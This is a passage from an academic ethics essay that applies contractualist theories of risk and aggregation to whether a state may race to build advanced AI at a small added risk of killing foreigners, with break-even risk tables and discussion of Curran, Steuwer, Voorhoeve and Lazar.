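In Dust and Wheel someone is certain to die, but a race with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 will probably kill nobody. Zameska adopts the *undiscounted reading* of the ex post view, on which a possible death counts in full no matter how unlikely it is. Otsuka favours the *discounted reading*, on which a possible death counts in proportion to the chance that anyone will suffer it.

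The undiscounted reading is very hard to accept. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but pass over a remote island, with a tiny chance that a plane will fall on its one inhabitant. If his possible death counts in full, however unlikely it is, it outweighs every passenger's convenience, and no plane may take that route. Here the ex post contractualist can't say that a death is certain, or even likely. Curran thinks a theory with this result would be unworkably cautious.

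Reibetanz Moreau takes a middle position, on which the victim's complaint counts in full only if we know there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that a trivial change can remove this certainty. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other. Now add a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms neither. Harm is no longer guaranteed, but it would be strange if this made a large moral difference. A gradual discount avoids the problem, because a 99.9 percent chance of a victim then counts almost as much as certainty.

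Steuwer uses a case called Guns to show how a gradual discount would work. Each of the forty million Californians has a gun pointed at them, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will die, a 26 percent chance that at least two will, and an 8 percent chance that at least three will. We can rank people by how they fare in each possible outcome and give every rank a complaint. The worst-off Californian has 63 percent of a complaint against death, the second worst-off has 26 percent, and so on.

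He then adds a case of his own, Gas, which closely resembles the race. The government releases a gas that has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California, and otherwise does no harm. Each person's risk is the same as in Guns, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. But the worst-off Californian now fares the same as everyone else, so her complaint shrinks to one forty-millionth of a complaint against death. When everyone shares the same fate, it makes no difference whether we consider a named person or "the person who will die".

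Steuwer's worry about whom an ex post justification addresses also does not arise when the risk is extinction. A government that races can address its justification to each particular foreigner, because if the race kills anyone, it will kill her too.

### The verdict on the race

Suppose that racing posed an *independent risk* to each person, so that one person's death made nobody else's more likely. If each foreigner's risk were 1 in 10,000, racing would kill about 790,000 of them, almost certainly between 787,000 and 793,000. It would be practically certain that at least one foreigner died, so on both readings the worst-off foreigner would have a full complaint against death. Domination is only a fifth as bad as death, so the race would be wrong even if restraint made domination certain.

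The foreigner wins too easily on the discounted reading. If a race added a risk of about 1 in 4 trillion to each of 7.9 billion people, there would be a 1 in 500 chance that someone would die, which matches the citizen's discounted complaint against domination. The discounted reading would therefore condemn a race with an expected toll of one five-hundredth of a death.

Steuwer illustrates the absurdity with a case where polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it would give each person an independent one in forty million risk of death. If the state government releases it, somebody will probably die. If Santa Barbara County releases it for its 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about 1 percent, which may be low enough to justify saving their fingers. So the ex post view could forbid the state to release the chemical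 while allowing every sufficiently small county to release it for its own residents, even though each person's risk is the same.

The danger from racing is a *correlated risk*, meaning that either everyone dies or no one does. Every foreigner has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so on the discounted reading the worst-off foreigner's complaint is *r*, that same 1 in 10,000. The citizen's complaint is *qh*, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times as large, so the foreigner can't reasonably reject the race.

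Ex post, we subtract nothing from the citizen's complaint for the danger that racing poses to her. We subtracted *r* ex ante because the same woman faces both dangers, but the ex post complaint belongs to a citizen who is living under a rival's rule and so has not died in an AI catastrophe. The break-even risk is therefore 1 in 500, twice as high as on the ex ante view. We could restore the subtraction by adding up everything that might happen to "the worst-off citizen" across all possible outcomes. Because the citizens all share one fate too, that would bring the threshold back to 1 in 1,000.

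| View | Break-even risk if people die separately | Break-even risk if everyone dies or no one does |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ex post, discounted | about 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| Ex post, undiscounted | any added risk | any added risk, or no verdict |

A threshold of 1 in 500 doesn't help the foreigner, because a government that looked after its own citizens competently would stop there anyway. Ex ante, her objection could restrain such a government within a narrow range of risks, but with this threshold she loses even that range.

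The foreigner could fare even worse under the discounted reading. The assumed figures make domination equally bad for every citizen, but occupiers usually kill some people and leave most alone. If a rival's rule were certain to kill at least one citizen, that citizen would have a complaint against death, discounted only by the 1 in 100 chance of a takeover. The break-even risk would rise to 1 in 100. The state would then be free to run a race with a risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100, even though that race would worsen the prospects of every person on Earth, including its own citizens. This is a good reason to distrust the discounted reading as well.

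On the undiscounted reading, the foreigner can reject the race even if its risk of killing everyone is one in a trillion, provided that the worst possible result of restraint is domination. But a rival who faces less competition might still build an AI that kills everyone, so citizens may have an equally strong complaint against restraint. Because the undiscounted reading ignores probabilities, it then gives no reason to favor either complaint, even if racing is a hundred times more dangerous. Nobody can promise that restraint carries no risk of extinction, so in practice this reading is useless to the foreigner.

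### Ten patients and a hundred million people

Curran gives the most detailed case for discounting a shared catastrophe. She argues against longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of people in the very distant future should be a moral priority. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have ordinary claims on us, so her argument extends easily to foreigners alive today.

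In her main example, Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who would otherwise die, or give the money to AI security research. A country of one hundred million people faces a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save fifty lives in expectation, forty more than the treatment.

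Ex ante, each patient can complain that Arthur's choice means near-certain death, while each member of the public can complain about only five chances in ten million. If we compare these complaints in pairs, the patients' are stronger. The ex post view might seem to support funding the research instead. Apparently, a hundred members of the public will die if Arthur does nothing and fifty if he funds the research, so he should accept the deaths of ten patients to prevent fifty others.

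Curran replies that this misdescribes what could happen, because either all one hundred million people die or none do, never a hundred or fifty. Each of them does have an ex post complaint, because she dies in one possible outcome. But we have to discount that complaint by the difference Arthur's donation makes to the chance of that outcome. This leaves her with five ten-millionths of a complaint against death, so the patients win again. Curran also argues that complaints this weak may not be added together to outweigh the patients' complaints.

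She supports the discount by asking what Arthur could tell the patients. If the risks to the public were independent, he could say that treating them would have meant letting about fifty other people die. That would be terrible to hear, but it would give them the right kind of reason. In the original case he can't truthfully say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have died if he had treated them.

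For Curran, the strength of a complaint depends on how much an action changes the risk, not on how high the risk was before. Curran makes this point in reply to the objection that Arthur's catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with, whereas many of the dangers that longtermists worry about may not be. Likewise, if everyone already faces a 3 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, the foreigner can still complain only about the extra 1 in 10,000 from the race. Curran allows that we might give more weight to people whose prospects are already very bad. That could strengthen the foreigner's complaint a little, but it would strengthen the citizens' complaints too, because they face the same 3 percent.

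Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with a further objection, that perhaps we should decide which complaints are serious enough to count before discounting them for improbability. A possible death from AI would then be as serious as a patient's death. Curran replies with the case of the man on the island. If we judged his possible death before discounting it, the passengers' convenience would be too trivial to count, and discounting the death afterwards would not change that.

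The race differs from Arthur's choice because its benefits are uncertain too. The patients will almost certainly die without treatment, but restraint raises a citizen's chance of domination by only 1 in 100, and a rival would dominate all the citizens or none. A state that races can't tell foreigners that it expected restraint to leave its people under foreign rule. It has to discount its own citizens' complaints as well, so the foreigner's complaint can still prevail if *r* is high enough.

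She loses that chance if even one citizen is like Arthur's patients. Suppose a single citizen has a fatal illness that only faster AI development would cure, and that racing is certain to produce the cure in time. This patient's complaint against restraint is almost as strong as a complaint against certain death. If we compare complaints in pairs, hers outweighs that of each of the 7.9 billion foreigners, and would do so until the race had a one in two chance of killing everybody. Surely nobody may gamble with humanity on those terms to save one patient. The ex ante view has the same consequence, so the problem is comparing complaints in pairs, not the discount.

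Curran doesn't claim that her argument shows we should neglect catastrophes. She expects some readers to take it as a reason to doubt longtermism, and others as a reason to start adding complaints together. It still seems to her that a plausible theory must forbid letting a train kill a man to spare its passengers a delay, and at least permit guarding against disasters. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

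### Is a shared danger easier to justify?

On the discounted reading, 790,000 scattered deaths are much harder to justify than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Many people would find this backwards, because the expected number of deaths is the same and extinction seems, if anything, worse to risk.

This conflicts with a principle Steuwer formulates as Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses are spread across possible outcomes. The argument is that death is just as bad for the person who dies whether she dies alone or with millions of others, so a small chance of many deaths should count the same as a large chance of one if the expected number of deaths is equal.

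Victor Tadros rejects this. He compares an option that is certain to kill one person with another that has a 75 percent chance of killing somebody, including a 25 percent chance of killing two. The expected toll is one death either way. Tadros would choose the second option, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid harm that is certain to occur, and because no one suffers the combined loss of two deaths. Steuwer replies that if lives really are separate, each death should count by itself. Tadros's view gives us less reason to prevent a second death than a first, and the second victim could fairly ask us to justify that difference.

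But Steuwer doesn't think ex post contractualists can keep the principle. They need to discount unlikely harms, which in Gas leaves only trivial complaints, although the expected toll is the same as in Wheel. They could give Gas the same weight as Wheel only by adding those complaints together, and then it's hard to explain why the football fans' complaints in Transmitter Room can't be added together too. If they give up the principle, they lose one of their best arguments against the ex ante view, which is that it neglects victims who happen to be unidentified, because they would neglect such victims themselves in Gas.

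Curran argues that an expected number of deaths has no moral importance of its own. It is useful when we can use it to predict what will probably happen, and so what we can say to the people affected. An expected toll of 790,000 is an excellent forecast when the deaths would occur separately, but when either everyone will live or everyone will die, it describes an outcome that can't happen.

That is a fair account of why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't show that the difference should favour the race. Suppose that racing endangers foreigners in equal-sized groups. Everyone within a group lives or dies together, and each group's fate is independent of the others'. The number of groups can vary, but each foreigner's added risk stays at 1 in 10,000, the expected death toll at 790,000, and the citizen's complaint at 1 in 500.

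| Independent groups of foreigners | Chance that any foreigner dies | Is racing permissible on the discounted reading? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | yes |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | no |
| 10,000 | about 63 in 100 | no |
| 7.9 billion | practically certain | no |

By this standard, the race becomes impermissible once there are more than 20 groups. A state with a hundred groups could then make its race permissible by connecting its AI systems so that a failure anywhere would spread everywhere, as long as each person's risk stayed the same. It would be grotesque to call this a concession to foreigners, since none of them would be any safer and a failure would now kill everyone.

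An ex post contractualist can reply that the state has made a real improvement by making it a hundred times less likely that anyone will die. This is true, but if anyone does die, a hundred times as many people will. Comparing people in pairs takes account of only the first change, because the worst-off victim's complaint is equally strong however many others die with her.

The example also shows that the ex post view has little to do with the individual foreigner. Her own prospects are the same in every row of the table. The rows differ in whether other people would die when she lives, and under the personal-reasons restriction she can't complain about that. The ex ante view at least gives her the same answer in every row. If extinction is worse than scattered deaths, the reason must be the number of people who would die at once or the loss of humanity's future, and pairwise comparison leaves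 out both.

### People who certainly exist

Zameska rejects the equal-loss principle for a different reason, which depends on whether there is anyone to whom we owe a justification. The argument uses a case in which you must choose between two options, Gun and Box. In Gun, you point a revolver at the person in front of you and pull the trigger once. One of its six chambers is loaded, and somebody has already spun the cylinder. In Box, you press a button that destroys an opaque box, and there is a one in six chance that someone is inside. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way, so under the equal-loss principle you should treat the options alike, perhaps by tossing a coin.

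Zameska says you should destroy the box. If someone is in it, you face two people with equally strong complaints, and you could justify either choice. If it is empty, pulling the trigger endangers a real person for no one's benefit, and she could reasonably reject that. You don't know whether the box is empty, but destroying it is justifiable either way. Contractualists care about being able to justify themselves to actual people, so they should prefer the option that is sure to be justifiable.

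In Zameska's terms, the person facing the revolver occupies a *definite standpoint*, a position we know somebody fills, while the position in the box is *indefinite* because it may be empty. When the burdens are equal, definite standpoints take priority. Zameska acknowledges that this has an ugly consequence. If there were a one in six chance that the box held a hundred people, you should apparently still destroy it rather than risk shooting one person. Zameska correctly attributes this to contractualism's general rule against adding complaints together, but that explanation is not very reassuring.

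The foreigner falls on the same side of this distinction as the person facing the revolver. She exists, and the state knows it. Only what will happen to her is uncertain, though her risk is one in ten thousand. Her standpoint is definite even though the danger may depend on events nobody can predict. Zameska discusses a version of Gun in which a quantum randomiser determines whether the gun fires, and the potential victim's standpoint is still definite.

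The relevant standpoint has to belong to whoever is exposed to the danger. One might object that it is instead that of "a foreigner whom the race kills", which probably no one will turn out to occupy. But then the standpoint in Gun would be that of "the person whom the bullet kills", which probably no one will occupy either, and Zameska's distinction would no longer hold.

Zameska tentatively suggests that contractualists could discount a complaint by the chance that no one occupies its standpoint. The foreigner certainly exists, so this would not weaken her complaint. Her possible death would count in full, as it does on the undiscounted reading, and she would face the same problem if restraint could also end in extinction. The citizens exist too, so she gains no priority over them. If a state had to choose between increasing the risk to living foreigners and increasing it to people who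 may never be born, the discount would favour the foreigners.

So Zameska and Curran reject the same principle, but only Curran's reason makes extinction easier to justify than scattered deaths. The same 7.9 billion people, all of whom certainly exist, are at risk whether 790,000 foreigners will die separately or the race might kill everyone, and Zameska's argument gives the state no reason to treat their complaints as weaker in the second case.

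## Whether billions of small complaints may be added together

Comparing people in pairs leaves out how many foreigners there are. If we add their complaints together instead, which is called *aggregation*, the race is wrong even though no foreigner could reject it on her own behalf. The race causes 790,000 expected deaths among foreigners, while citizens gain the equivalent of 646,000 lives, or 0.0019 of a life for each of 340 million people. But the margin is small. If domination were a quarter as bad as death instead of a fifth, the citizens' gain would rise to 816,000 lives and the race would be permissible.

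The break-even risk is the value of *r* at which the two totals are equal:

7.9 billion × *r* = 340 million × (*qh* − *r*)

The answer is about 1 in 12,100. Above that level and below 1 in 1,000, the verdict depends on whether we may add.

| Added risk (*r*) | Foreigners' total loss, in deaths | Citizens' total gain, in deaths | Verdict if we add | Verdict if we compare in pairs (ex ante) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
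| 1 in 20,000 | 395,000 | 663,000 | permissible | permissible |
| 1 in 10,000 | 790,000 | 646,000 | wrong | permissible |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.95 million | 510,000 | wrong | permissible |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 million | 340,000 | wrong | tie |

In this equation, the break-even risk is *qh* multiplied by the racing state's share of the world's population, which here is about 4 percent. Comparing people in pairs gives the answer that would be right for a world of one citizen and one foreigner, where the share is a half. Because the break-even risk falls with the state's share, adding complaints together deals much better with the microstate of forty thousand people, which could run a risk of only about 1 in 100 million. The total is also the same whether foreigners would die separately or all at once, so the state gains nothing by connecting its AI systems in a way that makes them all fail together.

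### Who would suffer the total?

The objection from the separateness of persons applies to both totals. Nobody would die 790,000 times, but nobody would enjoy the citizens' 646,000 either.

It is also less persuasive here than it is for the football fans in Transmitter Room. No viewer can lose more than fifteen minutes of the match, but a foreigner could lose her life, and her complaint is small only because this is unlikely. Curran doesn't think this difference helps the case for adding complaints together. On the ex ante view, we would be adding small changes in people's prospects, and nobody experiences the sum of those, just as nobody experiences the sum of the viewers' disappointment.

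A second objection, from Frances Kamm, is that adding complaints together can be disrespectful. When we are deciding whether to save someone's life, even considering other people's sore throats insults her. This is convincing when one person has an enormous amount at stake and the others have almost nothing, but it is much less clear whom adding would insult in the AI race. The person with most at stake is a citizen with a 1 in 100 chance of living under a rival power, and she has no obvious reason to take offence if her government also considers a stranger's 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

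### Ordinary life seems to require addition

On the other side, Fried argues that we can't regulate everyday risks without letting the number of people affected count. Nearly everything useful that people do has some chance of hurting somebody, so freedom to act always competes with freedom from harm. She imagines giving a flu vaccine to ten million people, knowing that it kills about one in a million. We can describe this as a one-in-a-million risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. Fried complains that philosophers often treat these two descriptions of one act as two acts with different moral implications. Likewise, the 1 in 10,000 risk to each foreigner and the 790,000 expected deaths describe the same risk.

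Even philosophers who are wary of adding complaints together decide some cases by numbers. Fried discusses a case of Kamm's in which a town must decide whether its ambulances may speed. Speeding would save five patients for every pedestrian it killed. Kamm thinks the town may allow it, because it prevents more deaths than it causes. But she thinks the town may not forbid drivers to brake for a particular pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die as a result. A government deciding whether to race is more like the town setting its policy than the driver who sees somebody ahead.

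But any of the townspeople might need an ambulance or be hit by one, so letting ambulances speed is a good gamble for each of them, while the race is a bad gamble for every foreigner. When some people face much greater expected harm than others, Fried herself thinks contractualists could give them a veto, and that this would be a real and desirable alternative to adding complaints together. She just doubts that contractualists would uphold the veto when it placed a very heavy burden on everyone else. So her criticism is weakest where the risks and benefits go to different people, as they do in the race.

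### Counting only the complaints that are strong enough

Most people seem to want to add complaints together in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve proposed a principle that would explain why in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), and defended it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). Suppose a health service can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or save some larger number from paraplegia. Voorhoeve thinks the service should prevent the paraplegia if the number is large enough. But he thinks it should save the life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches.

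Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 percent gave this pair of answers. About 31 percent would always save the life, and 4 percent thought that enough headaches or enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the life. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they are probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

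Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is a form of *limited aggregation*, the view that we may add together only relevant complaints, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest complaint opposing them. His "claims" to be helped correspond to contractualist complaints about not being helped. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. To apply the principle, we set aside irrelevant claims, then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, weighted by their strength.

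Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak to count by asking how much we may favour ourselves. Imagine that a man will become paraplegic unless he spends his money on his own treatment, and that the same money would cure a stranger's terminal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but the man may treat himself instead. We can sympathise with his wish to put himself first, so his claim counts, and enough claims like it can together outweigh a life. If he faced only a headache, it would be wrong to put himself first, so the claims of headache sufferers don't count against a life, however many there are.

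John Halstead objects that Voorhoeve's principle looks like a device for producing the answers people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that philosophers usually look for principles that explain confident judgments and also fit deeper moral ideals, and that his does both. The reply seems fair, because we already believe in the limit on self-concern, and it explains why headaches are different from paraplegia.

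Voorhoeve states his theory only for outcomes that are certain and for public action against natural harms. The race has uncertain outcomes, and people would cause the harms. The state would create the foreigner's danger, whereas a rival would be responsible for dominating the citizen. Many people think that a government needs a better reason to endanger strangers than to leave its own people exposed to a danger it didn't create. If they are right, the figures understate the foreigner's complaint. The uncertainty about outcomes is harder to deal with.

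### Harry and the choking child

Curran turns Voorhoeve's idea into what she calls the sacrifice test. Under this test, a complaint against one harm is relevant to a complaint against another only if a person may refuse to suffer the first harm even when suffering it would save someone else from the second.

Curran applies the test to risk in a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, and nobody else is around. The child will probably die if Harry does nothing. The road has poor visibility, so there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses. Curran thinks most people would say that Harry must go. If he must, then a tiny risk of death fails the test against a probable death, just as a headache does. She concludes that the complaints of a hundred million people in Catastrophic Risk are irrelevant to those of Arthur's ten patients,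 so we can't add the smaller complaints together.

Curran acknowledges that people might judge a more abstract case differently, such as one in which saving someone from choking meant entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She isn't sure she would judge it differently herself, and either way she gives more weight to how people judge ordinary situations.

Her conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the race. Arthur's patients face almost certain death, and each member of the public has a complaint roughly two million times weaker. In the race, both sides have only small chances at stake, and the citizen's complaint is nineteen times as strong as the foreigner's. Whether a weaker complaint is relevant depends on its strength relative to the competing one, so the foreigner has a much better case than the people Arthur leaves unprotected.

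It is hard to judge whether one foreigner should have to accept the extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death to protect one citizen from domination, because the numbers are so small. The same ratio is easier to judge with larger stakes. For somebody with forty years left to live, a nineteenth of a death is about two years. Giving up two years of life so that a stranger could have forty would be very generous, but few people would think it wrong to refuse. This suggests that the foreigner's complaint is relevant. If it is, the combined complaints of the 7.9 billion foreigners outweigh those of the citizens by 790,000 to 646,000.

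The line could be drawn elsewhere. In a numerical example in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) assumes that a claim is irrelevant when a competing claim is at least six times as strong. The number is only illustrative, but that cutoff would exclude the foreigner's claim. The next table shows how the break-even risk depends on the cutoff.

| A complaint is irrelevant if the strongest opposing complaint is at least | Break-even risk |
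|---|---|
| 6 times as strong | 1 in 3,500 |
| 10 times as strong | 1 in 5,500 |
| 20 times as strong | 1 in 10,500 |
| 24 times as strong | 1 in 12,100 |

Raising the cutoff beyond 24 makes no difference, because every complaint that could change the result already counts. So limited aggregation always puts the break-even risk between the figures for comparing people in pairs and for full aggregation. Even a strict cutoff leaves the foreigner better off than when she had to object alone.

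However, a sharp cutoff has the awkward consequence that a tiny increase in risk can reverse the verdict. With the sixfold rule, a race with a risk just under 1 in 3,500 is permissible, although foreigners can expect to lose over 2.2 million lives and citizens to gain the equivalent of about 580,000. If the risk rises slightly above that threshold, all the foreigners' complaints count and outweigh the citizens' almost four to one. It would be more plausible if complaints gradually counted for less as they became relatively weaker, but the theory would then need a scale of weights instead of one cutoff.

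### When one person's risk is large

The sacrifice test has a more serious problem. Suppose ten million people would each have to run a one in a million risk of death to save one choking child. Each of them, considered alone, is in Harry's position and should help. Yet if they all helped, about ten of them would probably die to save one child. Harry's duty to cross the road therefore doesn't imply that the risks to ten million people count for nothing when added together.

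In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar raises this problem for any ex ante version of limited aggregation. Suppose we can help either Xavier, who otherwise has an even chance of dying, or a large group of people who otherwise each have a one in ten million chance. Any one of them would have a duty to accept that risk for Xavier's sake, so on the ex ante view their complaints are irrelevant and we must help Xavier, however many of them there are. If there are more than five million, helping Xavier leads to more expected deaths than helping them would, a result Lazar calls "obviously wrong".

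The race can produce the same result. Only faster AI development would cure the citizen with a fatal illness in time, so her complaint against restraint is close to a full complaint against death. Under the sixfold rule, the foreigners' complaints would be irrelevant to hers until the race had a 1 in 7 chance of killing everybody. Limited aggregation was supposed to prevent such absurdities, but when we apply it to prospects, it does so only if nobody has a great deal to gain.

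Lazar concludes that relevance should depend mainly on how serious the possible harms are, and that unequal odds shouldn't stop us from adding comparable harms. A likely death and an unlikely one are therefore comparable, which gives the right answer about Xavier. This view also seems to settle the case of the AI race, because domination, at a fifth as bad as death, is surely serious enough to belong in the same sum. We would then be back to adding everything, with a break-even risk of 1 in 12,100.

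The difficulty is to allow this without also forbidding ordinary activities. Lazar takes paracetamol for a headache before driving, despite a remote chance that a side effect will make him crash into somebody. He thinks this is fine, so a principle must let trivial benefits outweigh a sufficiently small risk of death. But if millions of people do the same, somebody will eventually die. Joe Horton and other critics of limited aggregation argue that an ex post version would permit each trip but forbid the whole series.

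A defender can reply that a policy is permissible if each act it allows is permissible. Lazar thinks this might work if someone developed a good theory of how single choices relate to long series of them, but calls it "drawing a long bow". The race is an easier case because protection from a hostile power is less trivial than relief from a headache. We could therefore add up the complaints on both sides, whatever we decided about the paracetamol case.

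Lazar's own approach combines the two perspectives. He asks how much risk one person would have to accept to prevent a bad expected outcome for others. Suppose terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport, and each attack would kill a hundred people on average. More people pass through the subway, so each of them is in less danger. Lazar thinks you should be willing to risk as much to stop one attack as the other, because the expected number of deaths is the same however thinly the risk is spread.

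Lazar also holds that a person has no claim at all if she would have a duty to give way to the relevant interests on the other side taken together, whereas Voorhoeve tests each claim against the strongest single claim on the other side. Lazar first states the combined principle for choices that put only one group at risk, but we can apply it to both groups in the race. A citizen could hardly insist on protection from a 1 in 100 chance of domination if giving it up would prevent 790,000 expected deaths. Nor could a foreigner refuse a 1 in 10,000 chance of death if accepting it would spare an expected 3.4 million people from domination. So probably neither has a claim. In such cases, Lazar's principle is to choose whatever is best for people's well-being overall, which again makes the race wrong if each foreigner's risk of death is above 1 in 12,100.

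Critics also point to problems that arise when there are more than two options. A claim that is relevant in a choice between two options may become irrelevant when a third is added, even if nobody would choose the third. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's theory requires a cyclic pattern of choice and that Voorhoeve doesn't succeed in explaining this away. Lazar replies that if comparing people's claims produces a cycle, we should treat the options as tied on claims and decide by well-being. No cycle can arise as long as the state is choosing only between racing and restraint.

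### What happens if the rescue may fail

Lazar looks for a way to include outcomes, but Steuwer thinks ex post limited aggregation has such serious problems that we have good reason to stay with the ex ante kind. He doesn't want to rely on the discounted reading, because it allows only a single weak complaint against a shared danger, and that complaint may not be relevant. If it isn't, we would have to cure some sore throats instead of averting the danger, however many people it threatened. He thinks the mistake is to look only at the worst-off person when everybody else would be just as badly off.

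A better approach is to take each possible future and count the complaints of everyone who would suffer in it. This seems very promising for foreigners when applied to the race. If racing causes a catastrophe, all 8.24 billion people have a complaint about death, and if restraint leads to a takeover, 340 million citizens have a complaint about domination. Adding up these complaints, weighted by the chance of each future, gives 824,000 against racing and 680,000 against restraint. The break-even risk is again about 1 in 12,100.

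But Steuwer shows that this method lets complaints count too easily. In Uncertain Rescue, a miner, Anne, is trapped underground, and we can either rescue her or treat a large number of sore throats. We heard signs of life seconds ago, but there is a very small chance that she will be dead when we reach her. If she is, she has no claim to compete with those of the people with sore throats, so their claims become relevant. With enough sufferers, these discounted claims outweigh even Anne's claim to a nearly certain rescue. Because no rescue is sure to succeed, limited aggregation would never protect anyone in practice.

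The same thing would happen in the race. Under this method, the citizens' complaints are relevant only because nobody has an opposing complaint in the future where a rival takes over. If restraint threatened the citizens with sore throats instead of domination, their complaints about sore throats would be relevant too. Avoiding sore throats in a large enough population could then justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. So in the running case, this method gives the right answer for foreigners, but for a bad reason.

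We could instead require a complaint to be relevant to the strongest one in any possible future. Steuwer objects with a case called Desperate Rescue, in which the team has heard nothing from Anne for a long time and she is almost certainly dead. The money for the search could instead relieve many people's chronic pain. If their pain isn't relevant to a death, this rule obliges us to search for Anne however small the chance that she is alive. Similarly, if domination isn't relevant to death, any added risk of death would make racing wrong, however small. A foreigner might welcome that result, but it is no more reasonable than requiring the search for Anne.

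It seems better to discount complaints for improbability before deciding which are relevant. Steuwer objects with a case called Anonymous Rescue. Ten thousand people are on a sinking ship, and there is an even chance that exactly one of them is still alive. Each person has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being alive, so each complaint may be too weak to count against a small benefit to many others. Yet if we knew the name of the one possible survivor, we would have to attempt the rescue. An ex post theory shouldn't give so much weight to whether we know the name.

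This last problem doesn't arise in the race, because all the foreigners would die in the same future and there are no anonymous survivors to divide the chance among, so we can use the method here. It gives the foreigner a complaint of 1 in 10,000 against the citizen's 1 in 500, which makes hers a twentieth as strong. Under the sixfold rule, she would need the added risk to exceed 1 in 3,000.

Lazar has a good answer to Uncertain Rescue. On his combined principle, we weigh Anne's whole chance of survival against the sore throats, so it makes little difference that she might already be dead. Steuwer says that doubts about the ex post part of the principle must extend to the combination, but this doubt comes from judging complaints separately in each possible future, and the combined view doesn't treat Anne's complaint that way. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, suggests another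 answer. He thinks we shouldn't treat risk the same way in every case, and he reserves the ex ante approach for cases in which people's claims don't conflict at the time of action. The claims of citizens and foreigners conflict from the start, so if Walen is right, Steuwer's preference for the ex ante approach shouldn't settle the case of the AI race.

No version of limited aggregation handles every case well. But Xavier's case seems to me— 

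and surely to most people—harder to explain away than Anonymous Rescue, because millions of deaths could follow from ignoring small risks one at a time. That favours the versions that let foreigners' numbers count.

### A race could be wrong without wronging anyone

Johann Frick would reach a similar result without changing contractualism. He believes that contractualist reasons are only one part of morality, which is why he appeals to general well-being in the larger version of Miners. On this view, a race that no individual can reject might still be wrong because too many people can expect to lose too much.

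Lazar follows Horton in calling this a "dead end". If general well-being can outweigh fairness to individuals, then some number of headaches must outweigh a life, which is what opponents of adding complaints together most wanted to deny. Frick could answer that headaches should never enter the sum, but he would then need a theory of relevance like Voorhoeve's, with all its difficulties. The objection matters less for the AI race, because one can doubt that headaches ever add up to a death and still believe that 790,000 expected deaths matter more than one.

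Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, gives a reason to expect well-being to prevail when the stakes are this high. Most of us think we have a duty not to lie, he notes, but hardly anyone thinks the duty would hold if the existence of the universe depended on a lie. He worries that moral reasons other than well-being may have little or no role in such cases. On his own version of limited aggregation, which has a similar structure, we should satisfy one person's claim if it is much stronger than the claim of anyone who competes with her, and otherwise bring about the best outcome. People could disagree about whether a claim nineteen times as strong is "much stronger" when both claims are so small.

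Frick's view doesn't give us a definite break-even risk, because we don't know how heavily well-being must weigh before it overrides a citizen's complaint. If foreigners' total loss had to be twice the citizens' total gain, the race would be wrong at any risk above about 1 in 6,300. If it had to be twenty times as great, as with twenty expected deaths against one trapped miner, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 1,080, close to the figure we get by comparing people in pairs. At the assumed risk of 1 in 10,000, the foreigners' loss is only 1.2 times the citizens' gain, so even a modest preference for contractualist reasons would make the race permissible.

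By relying on this argument, the foreigner would also give up the claim that the state wrongs her in particular. If the race is wrong only because it is bad for people overall, an outsider who faced no danger could make the same criticism. But general well-being may include that of people who don't exist yet, whose absence she couldn't complain about before. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. If preventing each of those lives were as bad as a death, and nothing else in the case changed, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 150 million. However, a rival's rule could last for generations, so the state could also claim to be protecting future people.

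## What foreigners themselves stand to gain or lose

All the break-even risks so far assume that racing endangers foreigners and brings them no benefit. Defenders of the race will want to drop that assumption. If advanced AI leads to new medicines, the race may get them to people in other countries sooner, saving some who would otherwise have died waiting.

Let *b* be a foreigner's expected benefit from racing, measured like the risk, as a fraction of a death. Her ex ante complaint against racing falls from *r* to *r* − *b*. If the citizen's complaint against restraint stays at *qh* − *r*, the foreigner can reject the race only if

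*r* − *b* > *qh* − *r*, or 2*r* > *qh* + *b*

A small benefit barely changes this threshold. If *b* is 1 in 20,000, the break-even risk rises from 10 in 10,000 to 10.25 in 10,000. But once *b* exceeds *r*, the foreigner has no complaint, because the race improves her own prospects. The state could then tell her that the gamble was a good one for her, as Frick's officials tell families about the riskier vaccine. She wouldn't need much in return, since for someone with forty years left to live, a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying now shortens life expectancy by about a day and a half.

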